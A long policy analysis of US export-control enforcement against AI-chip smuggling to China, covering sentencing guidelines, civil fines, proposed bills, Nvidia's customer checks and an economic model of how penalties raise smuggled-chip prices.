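Thailand could help sooner by sharing customs data than by extraditing suspects. Taiwan's chip manufacturers and customs officers could supply serial numbers and the first shipping records, which would give a registry a reliable starting point.

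### How soon each measure could work

The table compares the measures by when they could start and whether they could find chips that companies have already sold.

| Measure | How soon | Chips already sold | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Nvidia's tool is in use; about a year for a wider requirement | Only if the owner installs the software | Nvidia requires its tool for neoclouds abroad; Chip Security Act pending |
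| Random inspections with chip tests | Now, where BIS has access and a list | Yes | BIS already inspects; no system for accrediting private auditors |
| Random return requests | About a year | Yes, if BIS knows the owner | Proposed |
| Registry | About a year for new sales | Partly | Proposed |
| Searches of trade and company records | Now | Yes | Already lawful |
| Whistleblower rewards | After Congress acts; cases may take years | Yes | Separate bill pending |
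| Licences for five more countries | Already in force | When someone resells or re-exports them | Interim rule |

BIS can combine several of these measures without waiting for the Chip Security Act by attaching conditions to export licences. For example, it could approve a sale to Malaysia only if the buyer registered the chips, ran location checks and admitted inspectors at short notice. A buyer who planned to run the servers in Malaysia would lose little by agreeing, but one who planned to send them to China would have to break the conditions within weeks, while the seller could still withhold the next delivery.

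## Prison sentences for export-control offenders

American law lets courts imprison a chip smuggler for decades, but the average sentence for evading export controls has recently been under two years. Congress could therefore raise the legal maximum without changing how long offenders spend in prison.

### What the law allows

ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison for each wilful violation, attempt or conspiracy. Wilful means roughly that the person knew the export was illegal. The law that ECRA replaced had allowed only five or ten years, according to *Statement of Deirdre D. von Dornum* (von Dornum, 2024), by a federal public defender. The increase was smaller in practice, because the old law had expired in 2001 and presidents had kept the controls in force under an emergency-powers act that already had a 20-year maximum.

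Prosecutors can also charge offenders with smuggling goods out of the United States, which carries up to 10 years, and money laundering, which carries up to 20. Greg Lui of EarthMade, who faces one count each of conspiring to break export law, smuggling and conspiring to launder money, could receive 50 years if a judge made the three terms run one after another, but judges usually let sentences for a single scheme run at the same time.

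### The sentencing guideline

Federal judges start from guidelines written by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which give each offence a level. The judge adjusts that level for the facts of the case, then combines it with the defendant's criminal record to find a sentencing range in months. The judge must calculate the range but does not have to follow it.

Guideline §2M5.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's manual (2025) covers the evasion of export controls. The offence starts at level 26 if the offender evaded national security controls and at level 14 in most other cases. Before any adjustment, the guideline range for a first offender is 63 to 78 months at level 26 and 15 to 21 months at level 14.

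The guideline does not adjust for quantity. Someone who smuggles 50 chips starts at the same offense level as someone who smuggles 50,000, so the guideline does little to discourage an established smuggler from sending more. In November 2025, the Commission removed a note that allowed judges to consider the volume of trade, the amount of planning and repeated violations, and to go outside the range in extreme cases. Judges can still weigh these facts under general sentencing law.

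The U.S. Sentencing Commission last changed the higher level in 2001, raising it from 22 to 26, which increased the starting range for a first offender from 41–51 months to 63–78. The Commission's *Amendment 830*, from 2024, added references to ECRA but left both levels unchanged. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, lists the subjects of seven amendments due to take effect in November 2026, and export controls are not among them. The Commission's priorities for the following year don't mention export controls either, but they allow for a response to new legislation.

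It is not certain that level 26 applies to AI chips. BIS lists one or more reasons for controlling each product, such as national security, regional stability or crime control. Von Dornum describes the case of a man named Komoroski, who exported two rifle scopes to Russia. BIS listed crime control as the reason for controlling the scopes, but prosecutors argued that all export controls protect national security. The judge disagreed, saying that their reading would put people who ship horses by sea without a licence at the same level as people who export nuclear detonators.

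In *USA v. Shih* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a base offense level of 26 for Yi-Chi Shih, an engineering professor who had sent microwave chips to China, because national security was one of the listed reasons for controlling them. The court did not have to decide which level applies when national security isn't listed. BIS placed its 2022 controls on AI chips mainly under regional stability, which von Dornum classes as foreign policy, so an AI-chip defendant could argue for level 14. Prosecutors could answer that BIS adopted the controls to limit China's military power. Their argument seems stronger, but if a court accepted the defendant's, the starting sentencing range would fall by about three-quarters.

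### Average sentences since 2022

The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports average sentences for a small category that combines export-control offences with illegal financial dealings with countries that support terrorism. The first row below comes from the Commission's *National Defense Offenders* and the others from later editions, beginning with *National Defense Offenses* for fiscal 2023.

| Fiscal year | People in the export-control category | Their average sentence | Average for all national defence offences |
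|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 18 months | 47 months |
| 2023 | 14 | 20 months | 51 months |
| 2024 | 14 | 16 months | 53 months |
| 2025 | 18 | 23 months | 21 months |

So few people were sentenced that one long prison term can noticeably move the average. If 17 people averaged 17 months and one received ten years, the average for all 18 would be about 23 months. The rise between 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence that judges became harsher.

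The last column is misleading for 2025, when the overall average fell by more than half although export-control sentences did not get shorter. In April of that year, the government designated parts of the Mexican border as National Defense Areas, and courts convicted some people who crossed there illegally of an offence that the U.S. Sentencing Commission counts as national defence. The Commission recorded 517 national defence cases in 2025, up from 255 the year before.

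The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts 65 convictions for fiscal 2025, which led to 2,668 months of imprisonment, or an average of 41 months per conviction. But its appendix, which omits two sealed cases, shows that 28 of the other 63 convictions concerned guns, gun parts or ammunition. Two defendants who were not convicted under an export-control statute account for 597 months, more than a fifth of the total. One received 405 months in a case about aircraft fraud and helicopter parts, and the other received 192 months for cocaine and money-laundering conspiracies.

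Only 11 of the 63 had convictions under ECRA or the emergency-powers act. Their median sentence was 30 months, and sentences ranged from probation to the 96 months that Shenghua Wen received for sending guns and ammunition to North Korea. None of the listed cases involved AI chips. The closest is probably the case of Lin Chen, who received four months over semiconductor manufacturing equipment for a Chinese company on the Entity List.

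Similar goods can also lead to very different sentences. BIS describes two cases in the same words, "oscilloscopes and spectrum analyzers to Russia", but Vadim Yermolenko received 30 months in prison and Alexey Brayman received two years of probation. The two had different roles and convictions, but a potential smuggler would find it hard to predict a sentence from cases like these.

### Why sentences fall below the guideline

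Ordinary reductions account for most of the difference between 63 months and about 20. Pleading guilty early usually lowers a defendant's offence level by three. Having no criminal-history points can lower it by two more, although organisers of a group generally don't qualify for that second reduction.

| Stage | Offence level | Range for a first offender |
|---|---|---|
| Evading national security controls | 26 | 63 to 78 months |
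| After an early guilty plea | 23 | 46 to 57 months |
| With no criminal-history points | 21 | 37 to 46 months |

Defendants who help investigators may have their sentences cut further, normally at the prosecutors' request. Across all national defence offences, the average cut in each year from 2022 to 2025 was between 53% and 70%. A cut of that size would reduce the 37 months at the bottom of the last range to between 11 and 17 months.

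Judges also reduce sentences for other reasons, such as a minor role in the offence or a family that depends on the defendant. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, 11.8% of people sentenced for national defence offences in fiscal 2024, the last year before the border cases, received a reduction for cooperating. Another 46.5% had their sentences reduced, by 55% on average, because the judge considered the guideline range too high for their case.

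Reductions are even more common for export-control offenders. Von Dornum counted 86 people whose main guideline was §2M5.1 between fiscal 2018 and 2022, 65 of them at level 26. Of those 65, 89% were sentenced below their guideline range, and these sentences averaged 17.6 months. At level 14, 52% of people were sentenced below their range. Von Dornum concludes that judges already find level 26 too harsh.

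That may be partly right, but the figures do not distinguish leniency from rewards for cooperation. Smugglers of sensitive goods may know more about foreign networks, which would give prosecutors more reason to offer them deals. Von Dornum was also speaking for defence lawyers who opposed a broader guideline, and acknowledged that the number of cases was small.

A defendant who goes to trial can receive a much longer sentence. Shih, whom a jury found guilty on all 18 counts, first received 63 months. The appeals court then restored one of the convictions, and the trial judge resentenced Shih to 85 months, still a year below the new sentencing range of 97 to 120 months. Shih's work also involved a Chinese developer of military weapons, so going to trial does not fully explain the gap between 85 months and 17.6.

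### How chip defendants compare

In June 2026, a California court imposed a prison term of a year and a day, the only sentence clearly for smuggling AI chips. That is shorter than the average in any of the four years. The extra day may have helped the defendant, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only on terms longer than a year.

A year and a day is about a third of the 37 months in the table above. If the calculation started at level 14 instead, the range after a guilty plea would be 10 to 16 months, and a year and a day would be an ordinary sentence. Either way, a dealer who read about the case would have little reason to expect anything near 20 years.

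Ting-Wei Sun's sentence, due in September 2027, will be more informative because the alleged scheme was much larger. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Obstruction can raise the offence level, while cooperation could lower the sentence sharply. If Sun receives two years, other participants in large schemes may conclude that diverting even billions of dollars' worth of servers brings only a short sentence.

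### Would a higher maximum deter anyone?

If Congress raised ECRA's maximum from 20 years to 30, a first offender at level 26 would still have a starting guideline range of 63 to 78 months, because the guideline does not depend on the maximum. Actual sentences would lengthen only if the Commission raised the offence level or added a scale for the value of the goods, or if Congress set a mandatory minimum. Raising the offence level alone might not lengthen sentences much, since judges and prosecutors could respond with larger reductions.

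Longer court-imposed sentences would barely affect the hypothetical broker, who would pay $2 million to avoid five years in prison. At a 10% discount rate, avoiding the average sentence of 23 months is worth about $0.9 million to him, so his break-even probability is 31%. A full five-year sentence would lower it to 29%.

The change would matter more to the salesperson with the $50,000 bonus, who would also lose $1 million in future earnings if convicted. The salesperson's break-even probability of conviction is about 2.6% for a 23-month sentence and 1.6% for a five-year sentence. If the chance of conviction were 2%, the salesperson would take the bonus when expecting 23 months but refuse it when expecting five years. Longer sentences could therefore deter some employees within reach of American courts, provided they knew what sentences courts actually impose.

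### Using long sentences to obtain cooperation

Prosecutors can also offer defendants who face a long sentence a shorter one in exchange for information. A high maximum sentence could therefore deter smuggling even if courts rarely imposed it, because each defendant who talks makes investigators likelier to catch the others. This is a better argument for harsher penalties than the claim that smugglers fear the maximum itself.

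Offering a shorter sentence in return for testimony works much better on smugglers who are already under arrest than on those nobody suspects. Suppose a conviction at trial would bring 60 months. An arrested smuggler with a 90% chance of conviction expects 54 months and should accept an offer of 20. If the trial sentence doubles to 120 months and the offer to 40, the expected saving also doubles, from 34 months to 68. But an unsuspected organiser with a 3% chance of conviction expects only 1.8 months now and 3.6 after the increase, so confessing makes sense only in return for nearly full immunity.

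Cooperation therefore multiplies the number of schemes that investigators uncover unaided. Suppose they uncover 10 of 100 schemes unaided, half of the people they arrest cooperate, and each of those has a 40% chance of exposing another scheme. Investigators then uncover 12.5 schemes on average, including those that later defendants expose in turn. If harsher sentences raised the share who cooperate to three-quarters, the total would rise to about 14. If investigators instead doubled the number they uncover unaided, it would rise to 25.

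The effect also depends on the sentence a defendant expects after a trial, not on the statutory maximum. Defence lawyers can look up the sentences judges have imposed, and a client who expects about seven years will not bargain as if facing 20. Prosecutors can already offer a large reduction under the current guideline, since someone facing 63 months can hope for less than 20 months. Both Alan Hsu of Hao Global and Sun pleaded guilty under the existing maximums, although only Hsu is publicly known to have promised cooperation.

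No published figures show how many new export-control cases begin with a cooperating defendant, so nobody can say how much more information longer sentences would produce. Some of that information would be false, because a defendant facing ten years has a stronger reason than one facing two years to exaggerate someone else's role. Investigators would need shipping or bank records to check the story.

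### Defendants abroad

A longer American sentence makes no difference to a suspect whom no country will extradite. Extradition treaties generally cover only conduct that is a serious crime in both countries, so extraditing a reseller from Malaysia or Singapore depends on whether local law also punishes the diversion. Malaysia's permit rule and Singapore's fraud law may help American prosecutors more than raising the American sentence from 20 years to 30.

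For a broker in China, an indictment is mainly a travel restriction. This could be a real hardship for someone who meets suppliers in Singapore or has children at school abroad, and it begins when the broker is charged, whatever the eventual sentence. Prosecutors can also keep an indictment secret until the suspect travels, which makes an arrest more likely but gives up the immediate deterrent effect.

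### A longer time limit for prosecution

One proposed bill would mainly affect how likely offenders are to be punished. It would give prosecutors ten years from an export-control violation to bring charges, instead of the current five (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). Congress made the same change for violations of economic sanctions in 2024.

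The proposal has had little visible opposition. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a 44 to 0 vote in favour on 22 April. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced a matching bill, which went to the Senate Banking Committee on 7 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

The five-year limit on bringing charges is short for these cases, because BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close one. For a single illegal shipment in October 2022, the month the chip controls began, the period ends in October 2027. Prosecutors sometimes have longer. In a conspiracy, the period normally runs from the last act, and a court can pause it for up to three years while the government waits for evidence from abroad. A timely indictment also stays valid if the defendant flees, so the limit protects people investigators have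 not yet identified much more than known fugitives.

If investigators had a steady 4% chance each year of building a case against a smuggler, they would have an 18% chance of doing so within five years and a 34% chance within ten. The real gain from the extra five years would probably be smaller, because companies delete records and witnesses move away. A smuggler would also give less weight to a punishment that came so late.

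The bill would cost little to adopt and would help most with old schemes that investigators discover through a cooperating defendant or a seized phone. But BIS already has more leads than its agents can follow, and a longer deadline could make it easier to put off difficult cases.

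## Fines and legal duties for companies

Nvidia, Supermicro and the large freight companies have assets that an American court can seize, and they can't stay in business without exporting. A harsher penalty should therefore deter them more than it deters a shell company or a broker in Shenzhen. BIS can also fine them without a criminal trial, so it does not have to convince a jury that anyone meant to break the law.

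### Civil fines and denial orders

For each violation, ECRA allows a civil fine of up to about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and BIS adjusts it every year for inflation, according to Legilist. The fixed sum rarely matters for AI chips, because twice the value is higher for any sale above $187,000, and a single AI server usually costs more than that. Illegally exporting the $55.6 million order that Hao Global placed with Lenovo would carry a maximum fine of about $111 million.

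In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove that the exporter acted wilfully. For a civil fine, BIS generally has to show only that the company exported something without a required licence, a standard known as strict liability. A company can therefore be fined for a clerk's mistake, though BIS considers intent when it sets the amount.

Until the licence rule of 19 November 2026, BIS had to prove the seller's knowledge in most cases of diversion through Malaysia, because a seller unaware of the diversion needed no licence. Now an unlicensed sale to most Malaysian companies is a violation whatever the seller knew. That change may expose companies to more fines than a higher maximum fine would. But if the seller obtains a licence and the buyer then diverts the servers, the seller's knowledge matters again.

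BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from exporting goods covered by American export rules and bars others from supplying it with them. In April 2018, BIS imposed one on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had broken the terms of an earlier settlement. Within a month, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. The government lifted the order in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership.

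The threat of an export ban is more believable against a distributor whose honest customers can buy the same servers elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would find it much harder to ban Nvidia, because that would also cut off American allies and cloud companies that depend on its chips. BIS reports 29 of these bans, called denial orders, in fiscal 2025, all against parties that courts had already convicted.

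### What companies have paid

The three largest recent civil settlements did not involve AI chips, but they indicate the penalties a large technology company can expect. In April 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. BIS also imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it, so Seagate would lose its export privileges only if it broke the terms of the settlement.

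Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, paid a civil fine of $95 million in 2025 for exports to companies on the Entity List. It also forfeited $45 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Forfeiture normally takes the proceeds of an offence, so the $45 million is a reasonable estimate of the sales. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million. Peters (2026) told Congress that this was the legal maximum. The maximum is twice the value of the sales, which implies sales of about $126 million.

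| Company | Sales involved | Civil fine | Fine as a multiple of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 |
| Cadence (2025) | About $45 million | $95 million | 2.1 |
| Applied Materials (2026) | About $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 |

BIS could have fined Seagate up to about $2.2 billion but took roughly 14% of that. A higher maximum would not have forced it to ask for more. BIS fined Applied Materials the maximum, and a limit of four times the sales would have allowed a fine of $504 million.

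BIS said that Seagate's fine was more than twice its profit on the sales. A company that would keep a $150 million profit but pay a $300 million fine if caught breaks even when the chance of being fined is 50%. If Applied Materials made a 30% profit on its sales, or about $38 million, it would have broken even at about a 15% chance. But these companies may never have made this calculation. Seagate said it had believed its sales were legal, and a larger fine does little to deter a company that doesn't think it is breaking the law.

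### The reported 18-fold rise in penalties

BIS says that penalties rose 18-fold, from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. In July 2026, Kessler cited the increase to Congress as a sign of how much enforcement had changed. BIS's rounded figures work out to a rise of about 20-fold, but the size of the increase is weak evidence of how often companies are punished.

BIS civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million in fiscal 2025, but 88% of the $108 million came from one case, against Cadence. The other 52 civil cases BIS completed that year totaled about $13 million. They averaged about $250,000 each, less than many AI servers cost.

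Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose much more, from $6 million to $216 million. The $216 million probably includes Cadence's $45 million forfeiture, but the convictions BIS counts also include many gun cases and some drug cases. The increase may be real, but the total is a poor measure of the penalties technology companies face.

The choice of 2024 as the starting point matters even more. Seagate's 2023 fine alone was almost three times all the civil penalties of 2025, so comparing 2025 with 2023 would show a steep fall. Kessler also told Congress that BIS had already doubled the 2025 civil total by July 2026, but Applied Materials' $252 million penalty is enough to account for the doubling.

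How often violations lead to fines matters to a company deciding whether to check its customers more carefully. BIS sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, more than eight for each completed civil case. Many probably concerned small errors. But the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied did not respond measurably to notices without fines, so letters that BIS never follows up probably do little to improve compliance.

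There is also some doubt about whether BIS pursues the largest companies. Unnamed insiders told CBS that Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and that Commerce investigators turned to the FBI as a result (CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). If the insiders are right, a higher maximum fine would have helped in those cases less than officials willing to pursue them.

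### The proposal to double the maximum fine

The ECRA Penalty Increase Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 5853*, 2025) would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. It covers only violations committed after it becomes law, so it could not increase the fines for smuggling servers that are already in China.

Representatives Keith Self and Michael McCaul introduced the bill in October 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853*. A U.S. Senate bill from John Kennedy and Andy Kim proposes the same fine amounts. Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January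 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Peters argued for higher fines by comparing ECRA with the law on arms exports, which allows fines of about $1.2 million per illegal transaction. The comparison is weak for AI chips, because ECRA already allows a larger fine for any sale above $600,000. Kessler said that too many businesses had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business". Self wants violators to "pay a price that actually hurts" (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). None of them offered evidence of how companies had responded to past increases in fines.

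A better argument comes from comparing the profit on an illegal sale with the expected fine. Suppose a server maker earns $1 million on a $10 million sale, and a chip designer earns $6 million on a sale of the same size. Under the present maximum fine of $20 million, the server maker breaks even when the chance of being fined is 5%, and the chip designer at 30%. The bill would halve both figures. It would therefore matter most to companies with wide margins, because a fine based on sales is small compared with their profit. But if the chip designer can sell every chip it makes, another customer would have bought the same chips, so the illegal sale adds much less than $6 million to its profit.

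One argument against the bill is that BIS can already fine companies heavily and sometimes chooses not to, as it did with Seagate. Another is that strict liability penalizes honest companies for misunderstanding complicated rules. CSIS notes that the government has slowed its training and outreach while fines have risen. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), also for CSIS, proposes four steps to keep the resulting burden on companies manageable. A phone call would do more than a higher maximum fine to help a small distributor comply with a new licence requirement it has never heard of.

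Higher fines may also do little to make companies report their own violations. BIS reduces fines for companies that do, so suppose it halves them. A company that learns it has made an illegal export can then pay half the fine for certain or risk paying all of it, and it expects to save money by reporting only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 50%. Doubling the fine doubles both amounts and leaves that threshold unchanged. A larger fine might lead a risk-averse company to report below that threshold, but a higher chance of being caught would encourage any company to report.

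### Gatekeepers

So far these fines punish companies for their own illegal exports. Gatekeeper liability instead punishes those who could have stopped someone else's offence but didn't. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argued in *Gatekeepers* (1986) that it suits serious offences that ordinary penalties can't deter, as long as gatekeepers can reliably prevent them and the law can make gatekeepers do so at a reasonable cost.

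Chip smuggling meets the first condition well. A fine has no effect on a shell company with no assets, but fining its supplier may keep the shell company from ever getting servers. BIS has already used a similar approach. Peters describes a $1.5 million penalty against the engineering company Exyte for failing to prevent its own Chinese subsidiary from making transfers to companies on the Entity List.

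A gatekeeper can stop smuggling more reliably when the smuggler can't easily go to somebody else. If each reseller independently refuses a front company 80% of the time, a front company that approaches five resellers has a 67% chance of finding at least one that accepts. If the resellers share their refusals, or Nvidia makes one decision for all of them, that chance could fall to about 20%. Nvidia is therefore in a stronger position than any freight agent, since a smuggler can hire another agent but has no other source of Nvidia chips.

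Freight companies and banks can still notice things that Nvidia can't. A freight company handles the pallets and may see workers changing the labels. A bank may see that the money comes from a company not named on any of the shipping papers. Morrison Foerster advises banks to watch for this, and for new companies that start making large foreign payments soon after the export rules change. ALX Solutions, for example, was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it allegedly smuggled, and about $1 million it received came from a Chinese company that was not a listed buyer.

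### What a seller must check

BIS calls warning signs of diversion red flags. If a seller cannot explain a red flag and ships anyway, BIS may treat the seller as having known about the diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren set out these rules in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), and pointed out that BIS can also penalise a company for causing or aiding someone else's violation.

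Under BIS's general guidance, a seller that sees no red flags and has no specific duty to check does not have to verify what a customer says. Two other sources describe a broader duty. Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, argues that companies must question customers, verify their answers and refuse suspicious deals. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) goes further, stating that BIS requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain.

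BIS has gradually asked more of AI chip sellers. Its May 2025 guidance told them to watch for buyers who lack the electricity, cooling or space for the servers they order. A seller can check the power supply by asking to see the buyer's electricity contract. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a buyer of 500 needs about 5 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia despite gaps between its declared data-centre capacity and its imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

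In June 2026, the think tank FDD (2026) noted that new Commerce guidance did not require chip producers to make sure their orders were not going to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. BIS's November rule now requires chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect Chinese ownership. Nobody has yet paid a fine that would show how much checking is enough.

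### The example of banks

American banks must already verify their customers' identities, monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. The government can fine a bank for having a poor compliance system, even if nobody proves that its managers helped a particular criminal.

Schneier on Security's *It’s Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* proposes that chip companies accept similar duties and that BIS sharply increase penalties for those that fail to meet them. Companies would have to audit their subsidiaries, customers and customers' customers. The essay's main example is TD Bank, which paid almost $2 billion for ineffective controls against money laundering. It argues that banks employ thousands of compliance staff because they expect such fines.

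The comparison between banks and chip sellers is useful but imperfect. A bank can see its customer's account every day, while a chip seller may lose track of a server after delivery. Banks also file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, partly to protect themselves, and investigators can't follow up on most of them. Chip sellers would file fewer reports because they have far fewer large customers. But BIS already has more leads than it can handle, and if sellers filed many reports just to protect themselves, investigators could miss the useful ones.

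### Nvidia's checks

Nvidia has tightened its checks under pressure. It reportedly cut its list of authorised customers in Asia by more than half in August 2026, after sending staff to data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing end users (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). Some of the customers it dropped may have been honest companies that could not provide the right papers, rather than smugglers. Nvidia could probably have made some of these visits earlier, when it was already selling billions of dollars' worth of chips in the region.

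Problems continued after the cut. In October, Dent wrote in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (2026) that US officials had reportedly highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. A CBS investigation in November found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Kenyon writes in *For Compliance Teams* (2026) that Nvidia lists such companies among its "preferred" or "elite" partners. Some of those sales may have been legal, but a seller evidently can't infer much about who controls a buyer from its American address.

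The server maker Lenovo accepted an order from Hao Global, a shell company with almost no assets. Prosecutors have announced no charges against Lenovo. The Wire China asks whether companies selling chips do enough to find out who their ultimate customers are. Requiring proof of a real site before taking a deposit might have stopped the order.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia says it follows the law but cannot control everything that happens to its products. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He said Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls.

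Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so later. The legal test is broader than what a company believed, because the export rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. A company that ignored red flags could therefore be liable even if it sincerely trusted the customer.

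In 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, according to Warren's letter, but at the hearing he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)). After the Supermicro indictment in March, Warren and Senator Jim Banks had asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's earlier remarks misled the officials who approved chip sales to China (Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026)).

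When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang said that the final users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. Warren and Banks had taken the opposite view in their March letter, writing that Nvidia's due diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced" (Senate Banking Committee). Nvidia can't watch every person who rents a server, but it can refuse to supply a cloud company that won't say who its largest renters are.

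A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The lack of evidence would be more reassuring after a thorough investigation. Huang replied "Not that I recall" when asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Investigators may have spoken to other people at Nvidia.

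Senators also asked Jensen Huang about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He said he had given her no confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Even so, the relationship was a conflict of interest that Nvidia's compliance staff and board needed to know about when they assessed such a large customer. A bank would normally expect its chief executive to disclose such a relationship.

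### Turning away honest buyers

Liability for customers' conduct can make companies too cautious. Suppose a distributor would earn $500,000 on a $10 million order, and would have a 10% chance of being fined $20 million if the buyer diverted the chips. The expected fine for selling to a smuggler is $2 million, so the distributor should refuse the order if it thinks the buyer is more than 25% likely to be a smuggler. If the fine doubles to $40 million, that threshold falls to 12.5%, and the distributor should turn away some buyers who are almost seven times as likely to be honest as to be smugglers.

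A government that considers each diverted server very dangerous might accept those lost sales. They would mainly hurt small or new companies in Southeast Asia, which have short histories and few references even when they are honest. Some might buy Chinese chips instead. Checking every buyer thoroughly would avoid many mistaken refusals, but an executive at one server maker called it "practically impossible" to verify all end users, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips* adds that tracing products to their end users would be too expensive and might drive legitimate clients away.

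These objections apply much less to large orders. A company cannot investigate everyone who buys a gaming card, but it can send somebody to check where a $50 million order will go. If the visit and paperwork cost $50,000, that is 0.1% of the order's price.

### Reasons not to look

A rule based on what a company knows can also reward ignorance. A company that audits a customer and finds 200 servers missing has to stop supplying that customer or risk a much larger penalty. A rival that never audits can keep selling and later say it didn't know. BIS may treat deliberate ignorance, which it calls self-blinding, as an aggravating factor. But it first has to prove that the company avoided the facts on purpose, and a company that never created an audit team leaves few records of that decision.

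Making sellers strictly liable for every diversion would remove this advantage, but it would also punish sellers whom a smuggler had deceived. It would be fairer and easier to enforce a fine for failing to make specified checks, whether or not any servers were diverted. A seller that made the checks honestly would owe nothing, even if it was deceived. For an order of 500 servers, BIS could require the seller to obtain the electricity contract, identify the buyer's owners, visit the site after delivery and report any servers it could not find. An official could verify most of this from the seller's files, without tracing any servers to China. The seller might still accept forged papers, so BIS would need to repeat some visits itself or use location checks.

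## Which designs cut the flow and which only raise the price

When a smuggler quits or goes to prison, the customer still wants chips. If another dealer takes the order, the punishment hasn't changed how many chips reach China. To lower that number, enforcement has to make smuggled chips so expensive that buyers take fewer, or keep smugglers in general from getting them.

### Penalties as a tax on each chip

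Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued in "Risks and Prices" (1986) that drug dealers pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. Caulkins and Reuter give examples in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010). If police seize a third of all drugs, dealers have to ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they deliver, and customers pay for the extra half kilogram. Dealers also want to be paid for danger. If a dealer would want $500,000 to serve a prison term and has a 50% chance of getting one, he needs an extra $250,000 to stay in business.

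Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, put this into a formula. For one unit, let c be the cost of the goods, A the cost of avoiding the authorities, p the chance of losing the goods and F the penalty when that happens. If smugglers compete, the price settles at

(c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

because the deliveries that succeed have to pay for those that fail.

Suppose that for an AI chip, the maker's price, c, is $25,000, and the cost of paying middlemen and hiding the sale, A, is $13,000. Grunewald and Fist describe one case in which smugglers hid a $120 million order by setting up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, then renting data-centre space to hold the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Suppose also that smugglers lose 4% of their chips and face fines and prison time equivalent to $10,000 for each chip lost. The price is then $40,000, or 1.6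 times the maker's price.

Doubling the penalty raises the price by 1%, to about $40,400. Doubling the chance of loss raises it by 5.4%, to about $42,200, because smugglers lose twice as many chips and also pay the penalty twice as often. Certainty affects the market price more than severity does, as it did for the hypothetical broker, because most of what smugglers stand to lose is merchandise. Becker and colleagues add that a larger penalty makes it worth spending more on avoidance, which lowers the chance of being caught. Better front companies would therefore offset some of the effect of a harsher law.

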